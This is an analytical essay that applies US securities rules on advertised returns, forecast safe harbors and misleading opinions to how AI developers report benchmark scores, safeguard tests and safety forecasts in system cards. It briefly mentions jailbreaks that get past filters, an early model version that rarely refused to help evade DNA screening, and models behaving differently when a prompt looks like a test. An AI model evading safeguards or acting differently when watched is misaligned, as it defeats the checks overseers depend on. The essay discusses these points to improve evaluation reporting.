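Since November 2022, the SEC's Marketing Rule has governed advertisements by investment advisers, who manage portfolios for clients. Its main comparison is between returns before fees (gross) and after fees (net), and it doesn't require a market index. Under the text adopted by the SEC, an adviser who shows a gross return must show the net return at least as prominently, much as a company must do with GAAP figures in its earnings release. Over twenty years, $10,000 growing at 10% a year becomes about $67,000, but only about $47,000 if an annual fee cuts the return to 8%.

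The two returns must cover the same period and use the same method. Some private funds wanted to calculate each one differently. Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million and sells it two years later for $121 million, a gross return of 10% a year. If the fund borrows the purchase price and collects its investors' money only after the first year, that money is invested for just one year. After $5 million of interest and $2 million of fees, the investors earn 14%, so the return after fees is higher than the return before them. SEC staff explain in *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that presenting these two figures together would violate the rule.

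Advisers can also mislead by choosing which results to show. An adviser who runs twenty similar portfolios can't advertise only the best three, unless leaving out the others makes no material difference to the results. If an adviser advertises the results of only a few investments from one portfolio, which the rule calls extracted performance, the advertisement must give the whole portfolio's results or offer to provide them promptly.

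The rule for similar portfolios would be useful for benchmarks. A developer could group its benchmarks by subject and confirm that, in each group, the published results were not materially more favorable than the full set. An outsider with access to all the scores could check that in an afternoon. Publishing all 212 scores that Anthropic gave METR, by contrast, might not help most readers.

SEC staff have recently loosened how the fee requirement applies to extracts. Read strictly, the rule requires a net return even for a single stock, although advisers usually charge fees on the whole portfolio. Staff took that view in January 2023 and replaced it in March 2025, as Foley & Lardner's *Updated SEC Marketing Rule FAQ* describes. They now won't recommend enforcement action when an advertisement gives only a gross return for an extract, as long as it labels that return as gross and shows the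 whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently, over a period that includes the extract's period. They treat characteristics such as yield and volatility the same way.

In January 2026, staff also relaxed their position on whether advisers who expect to charge new clients more than existing ones can advertise returns based only on the lower fees. Some advisers had believed they never could. Staff now consider that it depends on the circumstances, including what the advertisement discloses.

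The 2025 approach would save AI developers a lot of work. A card that divides a safeguard test into twelve kinds of harm could give every baseline for the overall result but only the new model's score for each kind. Severe harms should be an exception, however, because an overall failure rate of 1% could hide a rate of 12% for one pathogen.

### How Titan arrived at 2,700%

Titan Global Capital Management, a New York investment adviser, sold complex strategies to ordinary investors through a mobile app. According to the SEC (2023), its website advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan calculated this figure by assuming that the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a whole year, and it did not tell investors this.

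A much less spectacular result can produce that number. A year has about 17.3 periods of three weeks, so if Titan compounded the return, it needed a gain of only about 21% in the first one:

(1 + 0.212)^(52/3) ≈ 28.

At that rate, $10,000 would become $280,000 in a year, a gain of 2,700%. A three-week gain of 5% would have been about 133% when annualized. Annualizing such a short record magnifies any effect of luck.

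The Marketing Rule allows advisers to advertise hypothetical performance, which the rule defines as results that none of the adviser's portfolios actually achieved. These include projections and backtests, in which an adviser applies a strategy to past data from a time when nobody was using it. But the adviser must have policies to make sure that the results are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals, and must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations. The SEC found that Titan had advertised hypothetical results without adopting the required policies.

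The case against Titan was the first under the amended rule. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $1,050,052, which also covered other charges, such as conflicting statements about who held clients' crypto assets. The SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025) reports that the money compensated 19,164 investors. They received an average of about $54, though one payment was nearly $4,600.

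A one-word warning would probably not have been enough. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the release that adopted the rule, cites a case from 2000 in which the agency considered the label "hypothetical" insufficient to fully convey the limitations of backtested returns. In another case, from 1996, an adviser had advertised a backtested trading program that changed during the period the backtest covered, and some of its strategies had not been available at the start.

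Safeguard tests can have the same weakness as backtests. Suppose a developer trains a filter on last year's jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and then reports that the filter blocks 99% of them. The figure is accurate, but it doesn't show how well the filter will block the new prompts that attackers will write. The developer should state whether the test prompts existed before it built the filter, and report results on new prompts separately.

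Readers can also easily infer too much from a short record with no mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would have a run like that about one time in twenty. A card that reports "0%" should therefore give the number of attempts next to it.

### One safeguard score against five baselines

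Suppose a developer sends its new model 1,000 requests for help with dangerous biology, with all safeguards on. The model gives harmful help in 40 cases, or 4%. The developer could compare this rate with any of these invented figures.

| Baseline | Rate | How the new model's 4% looks |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model, same requests and method | 2% | Twice as bad |
| Competitor's model, same requests and method | 9% | Less than half as bad |
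| Human reviewers with biology degrees, two minutes per request | 3% | About the same |
| New model before safeguards | 60% | The safeguards prevent 93% of harmful answers |
| Developer's own risk threshold | 5% | Just passes |

The human reviewers in this example decide which requests are safe to answer, and they wrongly approve 3%. Their training and time matter because a virologist with an hour per request would presumably make fewer mistakes.

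A developer that wanted to look good would compare its 4% with the figure for the competitor or for the model before safeguards, while a critic would compare it with the figure for the previous model. The developer could truthfully call the 4% a success and the critic could truthfully call it a failure. A reader who saw only one comparison would have no reason to suspect that another would support a different conclusion.

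The standard error of the 4% is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.8% and 5.2%. The model may be over the developer's limit, and nobody can tell from this test whether it is better or worse than the human reviewers. It is probably worse than the previous model.

The previous model is the easiest baseline, since the developer still has it, but it can be too recent. If five models in a year each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, every card can truthfully report no significant change while the rate climbs by 2.5 points. Rules on investment performance avoid this by fixing the periods that firms report. A system card could likewise compare the new model with its predecessor and with the developer's best model from a year earlier, with both older models run on the current test.

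Competitors' results play the role of the market index. If other developers' failure rates fall by half because the test has become well known, a developer whose rate falls by only a third has fallen behind. But a model that gives harmful help half as often as its rivals may still give it far too often, so this baseline can't replace a risk threshold.

The result for the model before safeguards is like the gross return, except that here the gross figure looks worse than the net one. It shows how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose another model gives harmful help 8% of the time before safeguards and 4% after. It and the model in the table look equally safe to an ordinary customer, but the model in the table is much more dangerous if someone steals the models or finds a way around the filters.

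The developer's own threshold is the only baseline that leads directly to a decision, but it is also the easiest to change. It is much more useful if the developer publishes it before running the test. Otherwise, a developer whose model scored 4% could set the threshold at 5% without anyone knowing it had considered 3%.

### Baselines given and missing in system cards

The best comparison in Anthropic's September card is probably on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts scored 0.221. The experts took the test before Anthropic updated it, but the update changed older models' scores far too little to explain the 0.36 gap.

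The model's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks appeared next to Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, so readers can see that Anthropic finds the result concerning. To judge whether they should be concerned too, they would also need to know how a trained virologist scores on the same tasks, and how a biology student scores with a search engine. If the student scores 0.75, the model adds little, but if the student scores 0.20, the threshold may be much too high.

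OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra exceeds its authorized target and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards. If Astra had its safeguards on, the 48-point improvement combines the effects of the new model and the safeguards. Testing Astra without safeguards and Sol with them would separate the two effects. The Marketing Rule's same-method requirement would make OpenAI either report results for both models under the same safeguard conditions or drop the comparison.

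Earlier evaluation reports suggest that readers often can't tell the conditions under which a result was obtained. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers, dating from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully they described their context. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers evaluated but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, including whether safeguards were on and how much time the testers had. The scores measure the reporting rather than the quality of the tests, and newer cards may well do better.

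### How good are the human baselines?

A human baseline is a small experiment that can go wrong in as many ways as the test of the model. Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer should describe who the participants were, how it recruited them, how they performed, how their test differed from the model's, and how it drew out their best performance. The last item is easy to forget, and a developer may spend weeks on a model's prompts and tools but give unpaid volunteers an unfamiliar web form.

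Differences between the two tests can be large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts took the harder version, which has several correct answers to find, and scored 22%. That is 37 points below o3's score on the easier version but only 22 points below its score on the harder one. Reed and colleagues note that the easier version also used a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for all of the difference.

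What a score means depends on the question format. If a question has five options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right only about 3% of the time. An expert score of 22% would be barely better than guessing in the first format but evidence of real knowledge in the second.

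An average also depends on whom the developer counts as an expert. If ten virologists score 40% on average and the best scores 70%, a model that scores 55% beats the average expert but not the best one. The best virologist's score is the better baseline for a claim that the model can replace a rare specialist, but neither score shows how much the model can help an amateur. To measure that, the developer would need to compare amateurs who have the model with similar amateurs who have only the internet.

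Anthropic's biology trial for Mythos 5.2 provided a partial baseline. Its graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. That estimate is helpful, but it is an expert's guess about something that didn't happen, so it is closer to hypothetical performance than to a measured baseline. A second set of teams working without the model would have provided a real comparison, but would have cost much more.

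In their spring 2025 reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each left out something that a competitor published. Reed and colleagues found that Google gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology score but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human baseline but no intervals.

### How developers could choose a weak comparison

Requiring a baseline doesn't ensure a good one. In *Moving the Goalposts?*, the finance professors Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi studied the benchmark indexes that mutual funds named in their prospectuses. Funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones, which made their records look better by comparison. Funds with high fees, poor performance or departing investors were more likely to do this. The tactic seems to have worked, because the funds attracted more money afterwards.

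In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi suggest that regulators consider making funds compare past returns only with the indexes they cited at the time. A fund could still adopt a new index for future returns, but it couldn't use it to make its past returns look better.

AI developers could follow the same principle. If a developer has compared its models with PhD virologists for a year and a model then overtakes them, it could add a comparison with Nobel laureates, but it should keep the old one for as long as it uses the test. Developers also need a similar rule for choosing competitors' models, perhaps the highest-scoring publicly available model from each of the three largest rivals on a fixed date. Otherwise, a developer could compare its new model with a rival's cheapest one.

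The baseline before safeguards is the hardest to protect from manipulation. A developer could make its safeguards look more effective by starting from a model it had deliberately trained to be compliant. It could also make the underlying danger look smaller by starting from a model that already refuses many requests. The card should identify the exact version used and give its refusal rate, and outside testers should have enough access to that version to rerun at least some of the requests.

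### Paying for baselines and publishing them safely

Providing baselines takes investment advisers time and money. The SEC estimated that an adviser would need 35 hours to start reporting the standard time periods and 22 hours to comply with the conditions on hypothetical results. It put the first-year cost of all the performance requirements at about $673 million, or roughly $50,000 for each of some 13,000 advisers.

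Human baseline tests for AI could each cost a similar amount. Forty experts working for six hours at $150 an hour would cost $36,000, before recruitment and grading. A large developer can afford that, but it may struggle to find forty available virologists. It also can't reuse them for the same test without giving them an advantage. If several developers compete for the same people, they will all pay more for smaller samples.

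The obvious remedy is to share human baseline results. Reed and colleagues took the human scores they added to Google's results from published studies, so Google could have done the same with almost no extra work for tests with published scores. Whoever creates a new test could collect the human baseline once, with enough participants and a full description, and every developer could use it until the questions or format change. Sharing wouldn't help with private tests, for which STREAM allows a developer to explain why a human baseline isn't feasible and offer another point of comparison.

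Some baselines might also help attackers. Those who see a 60% rate of harmful help before safeguards learn that getting around the filters is worth the effort, and they can use a table of scores by pathogen to decide where to start. A developer could publish a range or report only that the model outperforms the average expert, but readers could not then make their own comparisons.

The Marketing Rule offers a partial answer, because it separates what an adviser publishes from what the adviser must be able to prove. Advisers may advertise a material fact only if they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks, and they must keep the records behind their performance figures. A developer could similarly publish the range and keep the exact scores, prompts and model versions for a government institute with the right to demand them. Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting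 sensitive details, and STREAM already accepts an independent body's statement in place of such details. Customers would still have to trust that body, but they could at least see which baselines the developer had withheld and who had examined them.

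## Would a safe harbor make safety forecasts more candid?

Baselines help readers judge a test a developer has already run, but many decisions depend on what will happen next, such as whether the next model will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A developer can only estimate that, and its lawyers may worry that a frank estimate will be used against it in a lawsuit. Listed companies have long had the same worry about profit forecasts. In 1995 Congress gave them a safe harbor, a provision that protects a speaker from liability under certain conditions.

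### Results, judgments and forecasts

Mythos 5.1's scores on the long virology tasks are measured results, and an outsider with the same model and tasks could check them. Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is "low" is a judgment. Two careful people could choose different words for the same test results, and another test might not settle which was right.

Events can eventually show how good a forecast was, and Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains one old enough to check. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might require its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. In May it released two models on the same day, Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections and Claude Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones. It called the decision about Opus 4 a precaution, because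 it hadn't established that the model had crossed the danger threshold.

The forecast was a useful warning and broadly right, but it is hard to grade. It gave no number, the "next model" turned out to be two models, and "require" could refer to a proven danger or to a decision to be careful. OpenAI made a similar forecast that month in the card for its deep research tool, saying it expected its models to cross its High threshold for biology in the near future. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, also as a precaution. Five months presumably counts as the near future, but OpenAI could also have claimed success if it had taken two years.

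One sentence can contain all three kinds of claim. Suppose a developer writes, "Our filters block 99% of jailbreaks, so we consider the risk low and expect the next model to be safe to release." Securities law would treat the 99% figure, the judgment that the risk is low, and the expectation about the next model differently.

### How the 1995 safe harbor works

Congress put the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast proved wrong. Under the statute, it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and those connected with them, such as executives or outside reviewers they have hired. The statement must also be forward-looking, which includes projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans for its products, and the assumptions behind either. A prediction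 that the next model will stay below a threshold for biological risk doesn't fit these categories well, since it is not a financial figure and not quite a plan. The SEC could add such predictions by rule.

A company that meets these conditions can defeat an investor's claim in two main ways. One requires the company to have identified the statement as forward-looking, usually with a word such as "expects", and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the actual result materially different.

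The safe harbor's other protection depends on what the company's executives knew. The company isn't liable unless the investor proves that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Recklessness, which can be enough for other fraud claims, isn't enough here.

A company needs only one of the two. Paul Weiss (2010) explains that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, read the "or" between them literally in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Janvier, 2026) advises companies to aim for the first. A judge can then dismiss the case by reading the warnings, whereas relying on the second is likely to lead to a dispute over internal documents and what people at the company believed.

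The law makes it easier to make spoken forecasts by letting an executive on an earnings call say that a statement is a forecast, that results may differ materially, and where listeners can find the full warnings. A chief executive predicting on a podcast what the next model will do could likewise refer listeners to the system card.

The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action over a protected forecast. A company loses the protection for three years after certain court or agency orders over securities fraud. Forecasts in GAAP financial statements don't qualify, and neither do forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors have had little chance to learn how reliable the company's forecasts are.

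That last exclusion covers any forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. The safe harbor also applies only if the company was subject to reporting requirements when it made the statement, so the date of a system card matters. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, nine days before it announced that its share registration was effective. Unless Anthropic already had to file reports for some other reason, the safe harbor doesn't protect forecasts in that card, though it could protect the same forecasts in the next one. A company that the statute doesn't protect can still invoke the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which lets judges dismiss a claim if the document's own warnings made the forecast too uncertain to mislead a reasonable investor.

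### Warnings that didn't count

American Express took losses in early 2001 on its large holdings of high-yield debt, the riskier kind of corporate borrowing. In its first-quarter report, it told investors that it expected substantially lower losses over the rest of the year (Pillsbury 2010). In July it announced a further $826 million charge. The company had warned of possible deterioration in the high-yield sector, but it had kept the wording much the same while it learned of new trouble in its own portfolio.

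The Second Circuit held in *Slayton* that this warning was too close to boilerplate to be meaningful. According to Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* (2010), the case showed companies that a warning must fit the specific risk. Many system cards warn that tests may underestimate what a model can do. A developer that repeats that sentence in card after card, including the one for a model that refused a third of the questions, makes American Express's mistake of giving a generic warning instead of one that fits the specific risk.

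A warning can also fail because the thing it warns about has already happened. In the D.C. Circuit's *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2015), investors alleged that Harman, a maker of audio and navigation equipment, had made optimistic forecasts while its unsold navigation devices were becoming obsolete. Harman had warned of various risks, but the court allowed the case to continue because, according to Cohen Milstein's *Past Cases*, a warning isn't meaningful if the risk has already materialized. Cohen Milstein represented the investors, but Pillsbury's *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2015), an alert written for companies, interprets the decision the same way.

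A developer could make this mistake with a weakness like the one SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. That version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening when its external filters were off. Had OpenAI released it with a warning that it "might in some cases" assist with evasion if its filters failed, the company would have presented a known weakness as only a possibility.

Harman had also called its sales of navigation devices "very strong". Courts usually dismiss vague praise on the grounds that no investor relies on it, but Simpson Thacher's *D.C. Circuit* (2015) explains that this phrase could support a claim because Harman tied it to a specific product and period. By that reasoning, "our safeguards are very strong" is probably harmless, but "our biology safeguards were very strong in September's tests" describes results that someone could check.

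*In re Quality Systems* (2017) concerned forecasts that rest on a false present fact. Investors alleged that executives at Quality Systems, which sold medical records software, had described a growing pipeline of likely sales and forecast higher profits when the pipeline was shrinking. According to King and colleagues, most appeals courts that have ruled on such mixed statements apply the safe harbor to the forecast but not to the stated fact. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went further in *Quality Systems*. It reasoned that if the stated fact is false, almost no warning about the forecast can be meaningful unless the company admits that the fact is wrong.

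If the developer with the 99% filter had tested it only on last year's jailbreaks and didn't disclose this, the developer could lose protection for the 99% figure in New York, and for both the figure and the forecast in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's approach suits system cards better because readers have little besides the stated results to judge a forecast by.

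### How an honest opinion can mislead

"We consider the risk low" describes what a company thinks today, so the safe harbor gives such a statement only limited protection. The leading case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. Investors then argued that the statement had misled them, even if Omnicare had sincerely believed it.

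The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But investors assume that a company has some basis for its opinion. A company can therefore mislead them by leaving out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. The Court's examples included a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, and one that says so knowing that the federal government disagrees.

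A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. If one junior lawyer objected and six colleagues approved, the company could usually leave the objection out, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting facts. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, where investors don't have to prove intent, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to fraud claims.

Now suppose a developer gives its model 300 questions about dangerous biology. The model refuses 100 of them and answers 120 of the other 200 correctly. The developer counts refusals as wrong answers, so the score is 40%, below its 50% threshold for concern. The developer sincerely writes that it considers the risk low. But the model scored 60% on the questions it answered. If the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, anyone who got around the refusals would have a model well above the threshold.

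A reader would assume that the developer had made a serious effort to find out what the model could do. The 100 refusals conflict with that assumption, so under the *Omnicare* test the developer should disclose them next to its conclusion. It should also disclose if a test lasted only an afternoon or if half the runs in its harness crashed. It probably wouldn't have to disclose that one of its seven reviewers would have chosen "medium".

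An outside evaluator's disagreement is more like the government's view in the Court's example. METR's estimate of the research speed-up inside Anthropic, for instance, came close to the company's threshold. A developer that concluded it hadn't reached its threshold would have trouble defending a decision to withhold such an estimate, but if it publishes the estimate, it can reach the wrong conclusion without misleading anyone.

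### Did companies forecast more?

The best-known study of the 1995 law suggests that it worked, at least at first. In a 2001 paper, the accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared forecasts by 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the law. More companies published forecasts of sales or earnings after the law, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that faced a greater risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the safe harbor caused it. The forecasts didn't become noticeably less accurate. But the study covers only a short period after the law, when technology shares were rising and many managers had good news to announce.

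A 2004 decision, *Asher v. Baxter*, threatened to undo some of this. The Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled that the company's warnings alone weren't enough to dismiss a claim, because it couldn't yet tell whether they covered the main risks the company had faced. Some commentators predicted that companies would respond by forecasting less. A lawyer at Paul Weiss wrote in 2007 that this hadn't happened, though that was a practitioner's impression and not based on a count of forecasts.

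Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that, while the safe harbor was the main reason to publish risk warnings, companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than other companies. The low-risk companies caught up after the SEC made risk sections mandatory in annual reports in 2005. A safe harbor can therefore improve the warnings of companies that fear lawsuits, but it does much less for the others. An AI developer that expects nobody to sue over its safety forecasts would have little reason to earn the protection.

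### The SEC chair's ideas for shorter warnings

Mandatory risk sections also became very long. Paul Atkins supported the requirement as an SEC commissioner in 2005 and expected two or three pages about what kept managers awake at night. He is now the agency's chairman, and in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* he complained that the section is one of the longest in the average annual report. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary from any company whose risk section exceeded fifteen pages. Many companies added the summary instead of shortening the section, and at many large companies the section grew.

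Atkins suggested two remedies in that February 2026 speech. The SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks that affect nearly every business, such as natural disasters and new legislation, so that annual reports could refer to it and concentrate on the company's own problems. Alternatively, the SEC could create a new safe harbor to protect a company from liability for failing to discuss the effects of a widely publicized event that was likely to affect most companies.

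Labaton's *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* summarizes an article arguing that companies might keep their exhaustive lists anyway, because they use them as a defense against fraud claims. That seems likely for the standard list, but the omission safe harbor at least addresses the fear that makes the lists so long.

Neither idea seems to have become a formal proposal. The SEC's agenda projected a proposal on the "rationalization of disclosure practices" for October 2026, though Cleary Gottlieb (2026) noted that such dates aren't binding. A June review of five recent SEC rulemakings by Dunshee, of the law firm Cooley, included no safe harbor for forecasts or risk warnings. On November 13 the SEC did propose a major overhaul of its disclosure rules for executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure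 Requirements*, 2026), but the list of rules to amend in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) doesn't include Item 105, which governs risk factors.

The standard list would suit system cards well. Every card could refer to one shared page for the usual caveats, such as that benchmarks differ from everyday work and that models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The card's own warnings would then be specific to that model. The omission safe harbor would be riskier. People in the field knew that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated after OpenAI announced it, but a customer comparing two coding scores might not know, and would still need to know how much contamination affected each score.

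### What an AI safe harbor could require

A safe harbor for AI forecasts could require much more than a warning, because developers would choose whether to claim its protection. The following invented forecast would qualify.

| Item | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Event | One of its released models scores at least 0.80 on both long virology tasks, with refusals removed |
| Deadline | June 30, 2027 |
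| Probability | 15% |
| Main assumption | The next model uses at most three times as much training compute as the current one |
| Contrary evidence | Scores rose from 0.55 to 0.70 over the last two models, and an outside tester puts the probability at 35% |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator, using the version of the test in force today |

Anthropic's 2025 forecast would have been easy to grade in this form. The phrase "one of its released models" avoids confusion over which model counts, and with a fixed score, graders don't have to decide whether the developer was only taking precautions. If the developer uses five times as much compute as planned, the forecast should stay on the developer's record with a note, because otherwise the developer could cancel its worst forecasts by changing its plans.

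The 1995 law imposes no duty to update a forecast. For AI, the developer should at least repeat each old forecast in the first card after its deadline and print the outcome. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The 15% forecast would score about 0.02 if no model reached 0.80 by the deadline, and about 0.72 if one did.

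This formula rewards honesty. If a developer believes the probability is q but publishes p, the score it should expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when the developer publishes the probability it believes. A developer that believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if it publishes 30% and 0.25 if it publishes 10%. That difference of 0.04 is a small penalty compared with the commercial value of looking safe, so scoring can't be the only check.

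Forecasts of some important risks can't be scored. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand per year, decades without one would give readers almost no evidence about whether the true figure was one in a hundred. Forecasts should therefore cover earlier and more frequent events, such as a model crossing a threshold, outsiders breaking a filter within 90 days of launch, or a serious incident of a defined kind.

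The law would also have to define which legal claims the safe harbor blocks. The 1995 version blocks private securities claims about misleading forecasts, and an AI version could also block similar claims by customers. California's frontier AI law already makes an exception for some good-faith statements about risk, but it doesn't require anything like the items in the table.

Developers may worry more about other lawsuits. If a model helps a poisoner, the victims could quote the developer's 15% forecast to show that it foresaw the danger. US law has a partial precedent for excluding such evidence. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly so that owners won't be afraid to make repairs. But a developer publishes a forecast while it can still prevent the harm, and excluding the forecast from court would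 weaken one of its best reasons to do so. It seems better to protect a developer from claims that its forecast was misleading but leave it responsible for what it did with the information.

### Would it shelter empty warnings?

The main objection to a safe harbor is that developers would take the protection and give readers very little in return. The 1995 law is open to the same criticism, as its four possible cases show.

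| | Meaningful warnings | Empty warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Executives believe the forecast | No liability | No liability |
| Executives know the forecast is false | No liability, if courts read "or" literally | Possible liability |

SEC Actions' *Meaningful Cautionary Language Under the PSLRA* reports that the Second Circuit rejected American Express's warning as inadequate, but the investors still lost because they hadn't shown that executives knew the forecast was misleading. In the bottom-left case, investors are worse off because the company's warnings could protect a forecast that its own executives don't believe. Harman asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may consider a company's knowledge when they assess its warnings. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement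 System*.

An AI safe harbor could require a developer to have both honest belief and proper warnings, rather than just one of them. It would be difficult to prove what a developer believed without years of argument over its emails. One solution is for several named employees to record their own probabilities before publication and file them with an outside body. If their median was 40% and the developer published 10%, it would lose the protection. These records should be compulsory, because otherwise a developer that feared them could tell its staff to stop writing estimates down.

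The contents of the warning would be easier to check than under the 1995 law. A judge in a case like *Slayton* has to decide whether a paragraph was specific enough. An outside evaluator can more easily see whether a developer gave a probability and a date, and whether it mentioned the outside tester's 35%. Some developers would still bury the contrary evidence in pages of trivia, so limiting each forecast to one page might help.

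Publishing many forecasts would help answer another possible objection, that a probability is impossible to refute. If a developer gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the developer can say that unlikely events sometimes happen. That excuse becomes less plausible the more often the developer needs it. Suppose a developer publishes twenty forecasts in a year, all at 10%, and six of the events happen. If the events were independent and the forecasts sound, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. Forecasts about the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice it would take more than twenty to reach that level of confidence.

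A harder problem is that developers can stay silent. Listed companies publish profit forecasts partly because analysts and investors ask for them, and hardly anyone with similar influence asks for safety forecasts. A voluntary safe harbor might therefore attract mostly the developers that are already candid. Requiring a few forecasts in every card would probably achieve more, and the safe harbor would then protect developers whose honest forecasts turn out wrong. Someone other than the developer should choose which events to forecast, because a developer could otherwise build an excellent record from events that are very unlikely to happen, such as by giving a 1% chance that its image generator will help someone build a nuclear weapon.

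## When does a misleading number create liability?

A safe harbor is useful to a company only if someone could otherwise hold it liable. US securities law lets investors sue over a misleading number, mainly under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. The SEC can also take action, even if nobody lost money.

### What investors have to prove

Suppose a listed AI developer announces a misleading benchmark score and its share price falls when the truth comes out. To win under Rule 10b-5, an investor who bought before the fall has to prove six things, which the Supreme Court listed in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011):

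1. The company made a material misstatement or a misleading omission.
2. It acted with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of securities.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The misleading statement caused the loss.

The investor doesn't need to have read the announcement. Courts usually presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who bought at that price relied on those statements indirectly.

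Scienter is often the hardest to prove. Under the 1995 law that created the safe harbor, investors must present facts that make fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. They usually must do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so many cases depend on former employees willing to talk.

Section 11 is much stricter, but it covers only registration statements, such as the one a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The company is liable for a material false statement in that document even if nobody there knew it was false. Suppose an engineer miscounts 20 failures as passes, and the prospectus gives a coding score of 84% instead of 80%. That honest mistake would defeat a Rule 10b-5 claim, but it is no defense for the company under Section 11. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable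 care.

Investors' main obstacle under Section 11 is tracing their shares to the faulty registration statement. In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Barclays partly for this reason, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). The investors had received their securities in a reverse split, which the registration statement didn't cover. Anthropic's registration statement is now in effect, so buyers who can trace their shares to it wouldn't have to prove intent if it contained a material error.

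### What the SEC can do that investors can't

The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. It must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but other provisions let it punish carelessness. It can also demand documents before deciding whether to bring a case, and it can enforce its own disclosure rules directly.

| | Investor, Rule 10b-5 | Investor, Section 11 | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
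| State of mind | Intent or severe recklessness | None needed against the company | Negligence is enough for some charges |
| Reliance | Yes, though courts often presume it | Usually not | No |
| Loss | Investor must prove the cause | Company can reduce damages by proving another cause | No |
| Silence on a required subject | Not enough | Can be enough | Can be enough |

### Silence and half-truths

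The last row of the table reflects a dispute about fuel oil. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit that would take effect in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

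In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that omitting a fact that a disclosure rule requires isn't enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Investors must point to something the company said that the missing fact made misleading. Justice Sotomayor's example of such a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents that he had dessert, as opposed to one who didn't tell them about the cake at all.

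A developer that publishes a 40% score on weapons questions without mentioning that its model refused a third of them has told a half-truth, while a developer that publishes no biology results has kept silent.

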